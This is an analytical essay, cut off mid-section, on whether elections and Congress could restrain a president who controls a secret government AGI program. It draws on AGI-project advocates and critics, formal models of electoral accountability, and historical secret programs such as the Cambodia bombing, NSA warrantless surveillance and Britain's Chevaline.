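# Elections and legislatures as constraints on executive use of a secret AGI program

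## What do advocates of a government AGI project expect elections and Congress to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Private companies, led by American ones, do most of the work towards both. Since 2024, several writers and one official commission have argued that the US government should run or direct that work. Some of their reasons concern spies and competition with China. They also argue that a government answers to voters and a legislature, whereas the head of a company answers at most to a board.

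Voters restrain officials through their power to vote them out, which political scientists call electoral accountability. Congress restrains a president through funding, legislation, investigation and, in extreme cases, impeachment. Both checks depend on information, and a government AGI project would almost certainly be secret to some degree. The US government withholds classified information from the public and lets employees and contractors see it only if they have a security clearance and need it for their work. Members of Congress need no clearance because they hold elected office, but they do not automatically have access to all classified information.

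Officials could classify the existence of an AGI project, the capabilities of its systems, or how they use those systems. Existence would be the hardest to hide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that everyone interviewed, from the intelligence community to energy experts, agreed that the United States could not conceal the project's energy footprint from its adversaries. Intelligence specialists said that splitting the computers across several sites would not solve the problem, because the links between sites would be too vulnerable. A project inside a company's ordinary data centers might be harder to spot, since a classified training run looks much like a commercial one from outside. Secrecy would therefore probably be partial. People would know or suspect that a project existed, but would not know what it could do or how officials used it.

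### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government AGI project. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company treated that as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then founded an investment fund for AGI, which gives him a financial stake in the subject, and in June 2024 released *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. The part on government is *IV. The Project*.

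Aschenbrenner's main claim is that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, whatever anyone thinks of the idea. He also argues that the government ought to be in charge, beginning with military power. He thinks superintelligence will probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a conflict. Whoever commands a superintelligence would then hold something closer to a nuclear force than to a commercial product.

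He argues that democracies decided long ago that elected governments control the military, and that leaving superintelligence with private laboratories would break with that decision. A laboratory's chief executive might gain the power to overthrow the government. He adds in a footnote that the executive would not need the staff's cooperation, because AI would have taken over most of their work by then. He therefore considers it radical to keep the current arrangement of private control.

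Aschenbrenner makes what he calls a Burkean case for trusting the government with AGI, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lasting institutions over reformers' new schemes. He argues that constitutions, laws, courts, checks and balances, and norms such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have constrained government power for hundreds of years. The US military could already seize power, he says, but it hasn't. By contrast, he writes that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. He also argues that nobody tries to restrain the government's nuclear power by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals.

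Elections come into that list only through the word "democratic". Aschenbrenner trusts the office and the institutions around it, whoever wins, and remarks that the country will need the government regardless of the administration.

Advocates say a little more about Congress. Situational Awareness does not predict outright nationalization. The companies might work for the Department of Defense much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, or agree more or less voluntarily to merge into a joint venture, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and it would probably have to be involved because of the sums and to provide checks and balances.

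Aschenbrenner's one concrete proposal for restraint, in a footnote to that point, is that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He writes that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and that he would rather not repeat that. This slightly overstates the secrecy, since officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944. Confirmation would let senators judge who runs the project, but they would learn nothing from it about what those people did afterwards. Aschenbrenner also hopes that a coalition of allied democracies would provide some checks. His model for it is the Quebec Agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt, which was itself secret.

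He acknowledges that people have given "scarcely any attention" to how the checks and balances would work or what a sane chain of command would look like. Even there, he is mostly interested in competence. In a footnote, he asks people who study American research institutions how to make the project effective, but not how to constrain it.

The record he appeals to is real, but it concerns powers that can be used only if many people cooperate. Officers and soldiers have to go along with a coup, and some of them may refuse. His own footnote about chief executives and automated staff applies just as well to a president whose intelligence service or armed forces run on AI. He also expects a year in which the situation changes every week and officials make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. He rejects ordinary regulation partly for that reason, but does not explain why legislative oversight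 would keep up where regulation could not. Kannegieter (2024) questioned his timetable, arguing in *Lawfare* that the forecast of AGI as soon as 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A later date would give Congress longer to prepare but would not by itself slow the critical period.

### Later advocates, and their doubts about existing checks

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on the security side of relations with China, recommended in its November 2024 annual report that Congress establish and fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It also recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority for the program. The proposal gives Congress more influence over the project at the start, but may reduce that influence later, because legislators who commit money for several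 years at once have fewer occasions to review how it is used.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, examined in 2025 how such a project could work, spending a year on it and interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, former cyber operatives and constitutional lawyers. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and they want the government far more involved. But they are much less confident than Aschenbrenner that such a project would be adequately restrained. Although they agree that the separation of powers has stood the test of time, they say that "traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this".

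They worry that too few people would be in control. Security requires a small leadership group, and if the technology works, that group could do directly what once required the institutions of a state. An official on a four-year political appointment might end up with more power than any leader in history, though nobody intended that when making the appointment. One person at a console might launch a crippling cyberattack or an automated persuasion campaign without anyone else's approval or knowledge.

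Harris and Harris use the nuclear chain of command as a model, which they found looser than most people assume. In some circumstances, they report, base commanders hold delegated authority to launch, subject to extra checks. An AI project would similarly need to let a few people make certain narrowly defined decisions on the spot and require them to pass others up to somebody with more democratic accountability. The analogy is limited because the operator of a nuclear weapon has roughly two choices, where to aim and whether to fire, while the user of an AI system can type in almost any instruction. The project would therefore need some way to validate instructions as well as people. Harris and Harris also ask how many officials should have to approve a major decision independently, and what counts as major.

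Advocates' more definite advice is that overseers should talk constantly and directly to the technical researchers, so that project leaders cannot filter what they hear. They also say researchers should have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. They want these safeguards in place before they are needed, because a small group that already controls the project could corrupt them.

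The Harrises say the project must ultimately be responsible to elected representatives, as the armed forces are to civilian leaders, but they leave how to maintain that accountability as a question for the project's designers. Checks take time to develop and slow the work down, and the project has to hold information about its major decisions closely to prevent damaging leaks. The Harrises also see a reason to commit publicly to credible oversight, because other countries will choose sides in a race for superintelligence and such a commitment would help the United States win them over. This gives officials a reason to promise oversight, but it doesn't show that they would keep the promise in a classified facility.

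By late 2026, people on the left were also demanding public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to expropriate the AI companies, partly because he sees them embedding themselves in the security state. Since that same state would become the owner, his proposal raises the question of how to restrain it at least as sharply as Aschenbrenner's does. Gibbons (2026) rejects the historical model, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

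### Two early objections

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western AGI project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note. Their best guess is that a single project would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power, but they call the overall question very unclear and warn that nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good.

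They trace the concentration to three effects of a merger. It removes rival developers, who have the expertise to recognize malpractice and a motive to expose it. It removes the commercial pressure to sell the best systems widely, so everyone outside the project falls further behind. It also ties the project more closely to the government, whose attention is limited (there is only one president), making the two centers of power less independent of each other.

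Good design could offset part of this. For example, many companies could compete to sell access to the project's models, and rules could bar the project from political lobbying or investing in media companies. Forethought objects that these safeguards would rest on policy alone. A government can withdraw its own rules, whereas a firm with competitors has to behave in certain ways to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that came close to explaining what would concretely stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Aschenbrenner cites the age of American institutions as a reason to rely on such checks, while Forethought looks for an independent party with the means and motive to enforce them, and a merger leaves fewer of those.

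Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, objects to secrecy whoever runs the project. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argued that developers who hide their most advanced systems shut out the wider scientific community, which might catch mistakes in how they control those systems, and leave a very small group to decide how to use them. His objection applies to the advocates' case because they want a government project partly for tighter security, which would reduce the number of people who could tell a voter or a senator that something had gone wrong.

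### What the premise requires

Elections and Congress can restrain officials who run a secret AGI program only if voters and legislators find out what those officials do with it, are able and willing to act on what they learn, and act in time. The advocates' premise depends on all of these conditions, and good evidence for one does little to support the others.

Finding out about misuse takes more than knowing that the program exists. A senator can't tell from a data center's electricity consumption whether someone used the systems inside it to spy on a domestic opponent. Outsiders depend on insiders for that information, through formal reports to Congress, whistleblowers or leaks. If Hadshar and Davidson are right about rival developers, a merger would remove another source of information.

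Legislators and voters may be unable or unwilling to act even when they know the facts. Secrecy rules may forbid a legislator to repeat what she has learned. She may belong to the president's party, or fear that objecting will look like weakness towards China. Voters may hear of an abuse but care more about prices. The Harrises quote a former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit who thought that legislators would have "a significant appetite to shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one AI laboratory might be, by which he meant moving the most sensitive research out of such companies. This is one person's guess, and it assumes that legislators did not already know.

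Whether voters and Congress can act in time depends on how fast events move and whether anyone can undo them. Voters who learn years later that a government wasted money can still punish it, which may make the next government more careful, but they can do much less about a leader who has used the program to decide who holds power. Harris and Harris believe that nobody could correct an excessive concentration of power in such a project after the fact. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months. Any restraint that relies on hearings or a campaign would have to work during that period.

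The advocates' claim is comparative, so failure on one of these points would not by itself refute it. Aschenbrenner says there are no good options, admits he is not confident in the government's competence, and calls a government project the only sane choice available. A weak check may still be better than none. Private laboratories are also hard for outsiders to scrutinize. According to the Harrises, some of them use their policy teams as a smokescreen for what they pass on to the government, and a former OpenAI researcher told them the board's function was to pretend to oversee the company, though some current employees disagreed.

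A private company that builds AGI would still face some outside checks. The government can investigate it, sue it, regulate it or, as the advocates propose, take it over, and its competitors would be glad to expose it. If the government runs the project, the company's most powerful outside overseer becomes its owner. A fair comparison is therefore between elections and Congress, which secrecy hampers, and the regulators, courts and rivals that imperfectly restrain a company. It should also include the option Hadshar and Davidson favor, several private projects under regulation, which a choice between the president and a chief executive leaves out.

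### Federal AI programs in public view

The public federal programs of December 2026 are some way from what Aschenbrenner described. The largest development effort is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads to speed up scientific research with AI. A 2025 executive order created it and compared it to the Manhattan Project. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

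Congress has had a visible say in the Genesis Mission. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. The mission's director, Darío Gil, calls Congress indispensable and gives demonstrations to the relevant committees. Advocates of a government AGI project have much the same relationship in mind, but the Genesis Mission's purpose and budget request are public.

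The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has a name that makes it sound closer to an AGI project than it is. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains that five days earlier he had signed an order telling agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to a newsletter, The White Rabbit Report's *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, so in official American usage it now covers even ordinary chatbots.

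The Force coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, and it will not act as a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a related task force, which coordinates investigations and enforcement (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

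None of these announcements describes a classified program to build AGI, and as of December 2026 no official announcement has confirmed the secret program that its advocates predict. This is weak evidence that no such program exists, because the government does not announce its most secret work and could run a program through a contract with an AI company without creating a new agency.

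## What must voters know for an election to restrain a leader?

Political scientists usually treat an elected official as an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others but may prefer to please himself. James Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) calls an official accountable to voters if he is understood to have a duty to act on their behalf and some rule lets them reward or punish him for how he does it. A first-term president meets both conditions even if he runs a secret AGI program. But voters may know too little to use their power well, and the main models of elections differ in what they assume voters can see.

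### Judging leaders by results

In *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), John Ferejohn models a leader who learns how favorable conditions are, then decides how much effort to make on the voters' behalf. Voters see only how well off they are, not the conditions or the effort. Ferejohn represents their well-being as effort multiplied by conditions. He treats all politicians as alike and self-interested, so campaign promises are worthless and voters go by the record.

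Voters can still exert some control by setting a standard and re-electing the leader if their well-being reaches it. A leader who decides to meet the standard does just enough to reach it, so a low standard draws little effort. If the standard is too high, he gives up and enjoys the office while he has it. In Ferejohn's simplest example, the leader facing the voters' standard makes an effort only when conditions fall in the better half of their range. Theorists have since found that voters would do better to start with a demanding standard and relax it over time, but this does not change what voters can see. In an earlier model by the economist Robert Barro, voters see everything and can demand so much that the leader is barely willing to stay. Ferejohn concludes that the more officials know that voters don't, the more they can take for themselves.

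Voters who judge a leader by how well off they are would detect his misuse of a secret AGI program only if it made them worse off before the election. If he used it to read a rival's messages, most people's lives would not change. A successful program might even protect him, because he needs to make less effort when conditions are good. Suppose voters require effort multiplied by conditions to reach 0.4. The leader must supply effort of 0.8 when conditions are at 0.5, but only 0.4 if an unexpected AI-driven boom raises them to 1. Voters could raise their standard if they knew the source of the boom, but officials might have classified that too.

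Ferejohn also finds that a leader can escape control entirely if voters care only about their own share of the benefits, because the leader can then play groups off against one another. Voters can regain control by judging the leader by the condition of the country as a whole. That would do little to protect a small group the leader spies on, since harm to that group would barely affect the country's overall condition.

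### Seeing the act and seeing the result

*The Politician and the Judge* (Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, 2004) models voters who see which of two policies an official chooses but may not learn before the election whether it was the right one. Some officials share the voters' aims and others do not, and voters can't tell them apart in advance.

An official who values staying in office more than getting her way will choose the popular policy, right or wrong, if voters have no chance of learning before the election whether she chose correctly. If that chance is high enough, she can have reason to choose the right policy even when she prefers the other. The chance multiplied by the value she places on staying in office must be at least as large as the value she places on getting her way. For example, if she values office four times as much as getting her way, the chance must be at least one in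 four.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that it can be better to leave decisions to officials who never face re-election, whom they call judges. The case for this is strongest when the public knows little about the issue, when finding the right answer takes a lot of work and when feedback is slow. All three conditions could hold for a secret AGI program. But a judge in their model does what she prefers, so the outcome depends on whether she shares the public's aims. They also conclude that unelected officials should have less discretion than elected ones, which is a reason not to give an unelected official broad control of AGI.

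Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) makes the best argument for some secrecy. Prat distinguishes information about an expert's actions from information about their consequences. He explains that when an employer watches the actions of an expert whose career depends on seeming able, the expert may ignore what he privately knows and do what people expect an able expert to do. This makes the decision worse and his ability harder to judge afterwards. For example, a president with private evidence that a new AI system is unsafe might press ahead because voters expect a strong leader to do so.

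Prat's argument supports keeping some deliberations confidential, provided that people can see the results of the decisions. It gives little support to hiding both the deliberations and the results, as a classified program might. In an earlier version of the paper, Prat found that transparency about actions and transparency about consequences complement each other, so seeing the consequences can make it more useful to see the actions. The expert in his model is also trying to look competent, whereas a leader who misuses AGI is trying to conceal an abuse. Some abuses would have no consequences that voters could recognize. If officials secretly used AI to sway an election, voters would see who won but not that AI had influenced the result.

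### A simple condition for deterrence

Suppose a leader is thinking of using a secret program to spy on a political rival. He would gain G from doing so. Voters have a chance d of learning about it before the next election, and if they do, his chance of re-election falls by Δ. Staying in office is worth V to him. If he cares only about these things, he refrains when

d × Δ × V > G

The left side is his expected loss at the election. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100, Δ is 0.4 and G is 10. If d is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36, and he refrains. If d is 0.1, the expected loss is only 4, and he goes ahead. The break-even point is d = 0.25, so in this example he refrains if voters have a better than one-in-four chance of finding out. Maskin and Tirole's threshold is the same condition with Δ equal to 1, because voters in their model always dismiss an official once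 they know she chose wrongly.

To learn about an abuse from a leak, voters must believe the account and connect it to the leader. If an insider has a 50% chance of speaking out before the vote, and voters have a 50% chance of believing the insider over an official denial, d is 0.25 and the leader only breaks even. The longer secrets last and the sooner the vote, the lower d will be. The leader also acts on his own estimate of d, so if he wrongly trusts the program's secrecy, he will go ahead, although voters may punish him later.

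Even well-informed voters may not react strongly. If Δ were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the leader would break even despite certain disclosure. Party loyalty or a weak opponent could keep Δ that low. Fearon distinguishes sanctioning, in which voters punish poor performance, from selection, in which they pick the best person for the next term. The two can conflict, because voters who look ahead will keep a leader who has misbehaved if they expect the challenger to be worse, and the leader knows this. Ferejohn avoids the problem by assuming that all candidates are alike, so voters lose nothing by carrying out their threat to remove a leader who misbehaves.

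In many later models, sanctioning and selection work together, because voters learn from misconduct that the leader is worse than they thought. That depends on how voters interpret the conduct. If they learned of illegal spying, some might conclude that the president was willing to do whatever it took to beat China, and think better of him.

Deterrence also depends on how much the leader stands to gain. With V at 100 and Δ at 0.4, he can lose at most 40, so an election cannot deter him from taking something he values more than that, even if disclosure is certain. Maskin and Tirole make a similar point about very important decisions, such as whether to go to war. An official cares more about getting her way on these, so the prospect of re-election influences her less. They still think elected officials are better placed than judges to make such decisions, because voters can see what an official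 chose and remove her if the choice suggests that she does not share their aims. Voters cannot do this if the decision is secret.

Ferejohn finds that voters have more control when office is more valuable, because the leader has more to lose. AGI would make the presidency more valuable, but this need not strengthen electoral control if the leader can use the program to win elections. Suppose secret help from AI would raise his chance of re-election by ten percentage points. With V at 100, this help is worth 10 to him, the same as G in the example. If V doubles, the value of the help and the expected punishment both double, so he is no more deterred than before.

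The condition also assumes that the election will take place and that a defeated leader will leave office. Maskin and Tirole likewise assume that nobody can evade the constitution's rules. A leader who could use the program to stay in power regardless of the vote would have no reason to fear it. The condition leaves out prosecution and impeachment, which could deter a leader who does not fear the voters. These also depend on somebody finding out what the leader did, though his own conscience could restrain him even if nobody found out.

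### Presidents who cannot run again

The Twenty-second Amendment prevents anyone from being elected president more than twice. A second-term president therefore has no re-election to lose, and V is zero unless he cares about something else that voters control. When V is zero, the expected loss is zero whatever the value of d, so better disclosure cannot help. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, a government AGI project would exist before the end of Donald Trump's second term.

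In theory, the problem could spread to earlier terms. Ferejohn explains that in Barro's model, voters know they cannot control a leader in his last term, so they refuse to elect anyone to a last term. The leader foresees this and has no reason to behave in the term before. By the same reasoning, voters lose control in every earlier term. In practice, voters often give presidents a second term, so they must have other reasons. They may think the incumbent is better than his opponent.

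Some evidence indicates that the prospect of re-election affects conduct. Maskin and Tirole cite research showing that American governors subject to term limits behave differently from those who are not. Ferraz and Finan (2011) found that re-election incentives reduced corruption among local politicians in Brazil. These findings suggest that some restraint is lost when a leader cannot run again. They don't show how well re-election incentives protect against abuses that are much harder to detect than local corruption.

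Ferejohn answers the last-term problem by treating the competitors as parties, which outlast their leaders and can discipline them internally. Suppose a second-term president values his party's hold on the White House at 30, down from the 100 he once placed on his own re-election. If disclosure would still cut the party's chance of winning by 0.4, disclosure would have to be more than 83% likely to deter him from taking a gain of 10. If he values the party's victory at only 20, even certain disclosure would not deter him. These numbers are again illustrative, and the drop Δ might well be smaller for a successor who could truthfully tell voters that he knew nothing about the program.

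The party may also have little hold over a retiring president. Barro suggested that parties could reward good behavior in a last term with future appointments, but a president has already held the highest office. Party leaders without access to the program might know no more about it than the voters do. Ferejohn adds that losing office matters less in a two-party system, because a defeated party can expect to return when its rival fails.

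If a president cares more about his reputation than about reelection, voters and historians have longer to discover what he did, because a revelation ten years after he leaves office can still damage his name. That makes concern for reputation a better safeguard than the desire for reelection, which restrains him only if the secret might come out before the election. But Maskin and Tirole assume that officials want to be remembered for great things, and an official's idea of greatness may differ from the public's. A president who believes that secretly crippling a rival's AI program would save the country may break the law for the sake of his legacy.

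Term limits also have some advantages. Smart and Sturm (2013) argue that public-spirited politicians who want re-election may avoid doing what is right for voters if it would hurt them at the polls. Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, likewise find that officials' efforts to build a reputation can be good or bad for society. A president who didn't need to win again might be more willing to pause a popular but dangerous project. This helps only if the president wants to do the right thing, because a final term also removes the threat of electoral defeat for a president who doesn't.

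### Choosing leaders who would not misuse the program

Advocates of a government project can reply that voters do not need to see secret acts if they choose trustworthy leaders. A president who refuses to spy on opponents because he thinks it wrong will refuse even when nobody could find out. Selection can therefore restrain a president even when d is zero, which sanctioning cannot do. Selection also works in a second term and does not depend on voters reacting in time. Voters already rely on it when they choose who will command the nuclear arsenal.

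Most presidential candidates have had long public careers, so voters have some evidence of their character. Voters can see whether a candidate told the truth when doing so hurt him, obeyed court rulings he disliked and appointed people willing to contradict him. If honesty and restraint are fairly stable traits, people who show them in public are more likely to show them in secret.

Voters can learn little from the conduct of candidates who know they are being watched. Maskin and Tirole show that when officials care greatly about staying in office and voters will not learn in time whether a decision was right, good and bad officials alike make the popular choice. A governor who obeys the law only because reporters would catch him has the same public record as one who would obey it anyway. They would act differently only after gaining control of a program that reporters cannot see.

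When officials act on their real preferences, voters can learn about their aims from the decisions they see. Suppose that 60% of candidates share the voters' aims and that the popular policy is the right one 70% of the time. Under Maskin and Tirole's assumptions, voters who see an official choose the popular policy should raise their estimate that she shares their aims from 60% to about 78%. If she chooses the unpopular one, they should lower it to about 39%. If her choice is secret, their estimate stays at 60%. Voters may therefore learn almost nothing during a president's first term about how he uses a classified program, although they will learn from the rest of what he does.

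Secrecy weakens one of the main benefits of re-election. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government points out that term limits make selection worse by excluding an incumbent whom voters may already have identified as better than average. With a secret AGI program, the incumbent can run again, but voters must decide whether to trust him with AGI without knowing what he has already done with it.

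No candidate has a record of using this kind of power. Conduct as a senator or governor may be a poor guide to how someone would use a system that could defeat their opponents without help from the army or civil service. Previous service in a secret program would be better evidence, but voters would know about it only if the government declassified it or former colleagues talked. Secrecy also makes the comparison with nuclear weapons less reassuring, because voters would notice if a president used a nuclear weapon, but he could use AI for surveillance or persuasion many times without their knowing.

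Secrecy might also change who runs for office. Maskin and Tirole argue that better feedback about performance tends to improve the pool of candidates, because it makes office more attractive to people who share the public's aims and less attractive to those who don't. A powerful program that voters can't monitor would probably have the opposite effect.

Even if voters usually choose well, the cumulative risk of misuse grows with each new president. If each winner independently has a 90% chance of never misusing the program, the chance that four presidents in a row would all refrain is about 66%. Voters also choose only the president, who appoints the people with daily access to the systems, so voters have to rely on his judgment of those people as well as on his own restraint.

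A candidate could give voters somewhat better evidence by supporting limits on himself, such as inspectors he could not dismiss. A candidate who planned to misuse the program would have more to lose from such limits than one who did not. A campaign promise alone would be weak evidence, because in Maskin and Tirole's model candidates say whatever helps them win unless something forces them to keep their word. Voters would learn more if the candidate helped put the limits into law before taking office.

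## Have voters been able to judge secret programs in time?

Whether voters learn of a secret act before they next vote depends heavily on the disclosure lag, the time between the start of the act and the public learning of it. Three well-documented programs illustrate how long this lag can be. The United States secretly bombed Cambodia from 1969. From October 2001, its National Security Agency (NSA) monitored some Americans' international calls and emails without seeking warrants. British governments of both main parties hid Chevaline, an expensive upgrade to the front end of the country's Polaris nuclear missiles. Between them, the two countries held seven national elections while these programs were secret.

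| Program | Start | First substantial disclosure | Disclosure lag | National elections in between | Next national election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Cambodia | 18 March 1969 | July 1973, Senate hearings | About 4 years 4 months | 1970, 1972 | 1974: Republicans lost 49 House seats, after Nixon had resigned over Watergate |
| NSA warrantless surveillance | 4 October 2001 | 16 December 2005, *New York Times* | About 4 years 2 months | 2002, 2004 | 2006: Republicans lost both chambers, with the Iraq war a leading issue |
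| Chevaline | 30 October 1973 | 24 January 1980, House of Commons | About 6 years 3 months | February 1974, October 1974, 1979 | 1983: Conservatives re-elected with a majority of 144 |

Chevaline's start date in the table is the day ministers approved its development. Stoddart and Baylis (2003), in *Britain and the Chevaline Project*, trace the hidden work back to 1967, which would double the lag before disclosure and add the 1970 election to those held during it. The disclosure date for Cambodia is also open to dispute, because a newspaper reported the bombing within two months.

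### A correct report that changed little

American B-52s bombed North Vietnamese and Viet Cong bases in Cambodia for 14 months, starting on 18 March 1969, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation MENU Begins*. To hide the raids, commanders briefed crews on targets in South Vietnam, then redirected the bombers in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* adds that the military destroyed the records of the real strikes and filed reports listing the targets in South Vietnam. *Richard Nixon, John Connally, H. R. “Bob” Haldeman, and Henry A. Kissinger*, by Hughes, Matthews and Selverstone, uses a White House recording to show that President Nixon did not tell even his Treasury Secretary, John Connally, about the bombing until May 1972.

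The New York Times reported the bombing of Cambodia on 9 May 1969, and the White House reacted by ordering wiretaps. But Air & Space Forces Magazine dates public knowledge to the Senate hearings of July 1973, which is the better date for judging what voters knew at elections. Until then, voters had little evidence beyond one accurate story without official confirmation, particularly as Nixon kept insisting that the United States had not intervened in Cambodia before its publicly announced invasion of 1970.

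The story gained wide attention only when a participant testified. Hal Knight, a retired major who had supervised radar crews in South Vietnam, told senators that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. There were 3,695 B-52 attacks in all, according to American Heritage. Former Defense Secretary Melvin Laird denied for three weeks that he had ordered any falsification. Then the Senate Armed Services Committee released a top-secret memorandum from November 1969 which, according to TIME's *The World*, showed that he had approved it.

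By then the bombing had been over for three years and Nixon had won 49 states in the 1972 election. Secrecy probably did not decide that election, because he won by 23 percentage points and voters already knew about the 1970 invasion. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee rejected a proposed article of impeachment over the bombing by 26 votes to 12. Nixon resigned the next month because of Watergate.

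### The story the New York Times held

President George W. Bush authorized the NSA program as an emergency measure after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and kept renewing it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required a special court's approval for this kind of interception. The administration briefed a few legislators in secret, but voters knew nothing about the program.

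The program caused a crisis inside the government in 2004, an election year. In March, James Comey, who was standing in for the sick attorney general, refused to certify that it was lawful. Bush renewed it anyway, then agreed to changes after Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. In April, Bush told an audience in Buffalo that a wiretap required a court order. When the remark resurfaced, the White House said he had been talking about the Patriot Act, a different source of surveillance powers.

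By that autumn two New York Times reporters, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, had learned of the program and drafted an article. Officials urged the paper not to publish it, arguing that it would alert terrorists. The executive editor, Bill Keller, held the story. Bush won the election by 2.4 percentage points, but he would have lost if about 60,000 voters in Ohio had switched to John Kerry. No one can know whether the story would have changed any votes, or in whose favor. Bush was running as the candidate who would do whatever it took to stop terrorists, so the program might have won him votes.

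The reporters tried again after the election, and the editors refused again. Risen then put the material in a book due out in January 2006, which gave the paper a reason to publish first. Bush met Keller and the publisher in the Oval Office in December 2005 and asked them to keep holding the story. The paper published it on 16 December.

According to the article, the paper had delayed publication for a year, at the government's request, to do more reporting. A year before publication, the election was already over, so readers could easily conclude that the paper did not have the story when they voted. In August 2006 Keller told Byron Calame, the public editor who examined complaints about the paper's journalism, that the editors had been discussing a draft just before election day. Keller conceded that the article's description of the delay had been poorly worded.

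Keller gave several reasons for the delay. In December 2005 he said officials had assured the editors that everyone involved was satisfied the program was legal, and that the reporters later learned how serious the doubts inside the government were. He told Calame that fairness also mattered, because a candidate needs time to answer a damaging story before people vote. In 2013 he told a later public editor, Margaret Sullivan, that the trauma of September 11 was still affecting the country and the newspaper in 2004.

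Fairness was some reason to hold the story before the election, since a false report in the last week of a campaign could swing the vote before anyone corrected it, but it doesn't explain why the paper refused the story again in December. The officials' assurance about the program's legality probably mattered more. They gave it some months after the head of the FBI had been ready to resign over the program, and the editors could not check it because that dispute was secret too. One editor, relying partly on misleading information from the government, decided whether more than 120 million voters would learn of the program before they voted. Edward Snowden, the contractor who copied a far larger set of NSA documents in 2013, cited the delay as a reason for taking them to other journalists.

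Even then, the public learned only part of the truth. Bush confirmed the interceptions that the Times had described, but the program had also collected telephone and internet records in bulk. USA Today reported some of this in 2006, but the government did not acknowledge it until 2013. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the whole program, according to their *Unclassified Report on the Presidents Surveillance Program 2009* (2009). The National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) notes that the inspectors general criticized the Justice Department memoranda used to justify the program. The Justice Department's inspector general released part of the longer, classified version of the report only after the Times sued for it. The presidential elections of 2008 and 2012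 therefore also took place before voters knew the program's full extent.

Voters had little chance to punish anyone for the part they did know about. Bush could not run again. Polls in early 2006 found the public split roughly evenly, largely along party lines. In 2008 Congress legalized much of the surveillance and protected the telephone companies from lawsuits over it. Barack Obama voted for the bill and John McCain supported it, so voters could not object by choosing either major candidate that November.

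### Chevaline and a secret shared by both parties

The House of Commons can dismiss a British government by majority vote at any time, so its members do not have to wait for an election to act on what they learn. But governments of both parties avoided telling them about Chevaline for more than six years.

The British Academy's *Chronology* of British nuclear decisions shows how few people decided. On 30 October 1973, the Conservative prime minister Edward Heath and three other ministers approved development of the project, which was meant to get Polaris missiles past the defenses the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Heath lost office after an election four months later. His Labour successor, Harold Wilson, consulted two colleagues in April 1974 and approved a nuclear test for the project.

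Labour then fought the October 1974 election on a manifesto that renounced any move towards a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Six weeks after polling day, Wilson told the full Cabinet that the planned improvements were relatively cheap and would not involve new missiles. His statement was consistent with the manifesto if Chevaline was only an improvement to Polaris, but voters had no opportunity to judge whether it was.

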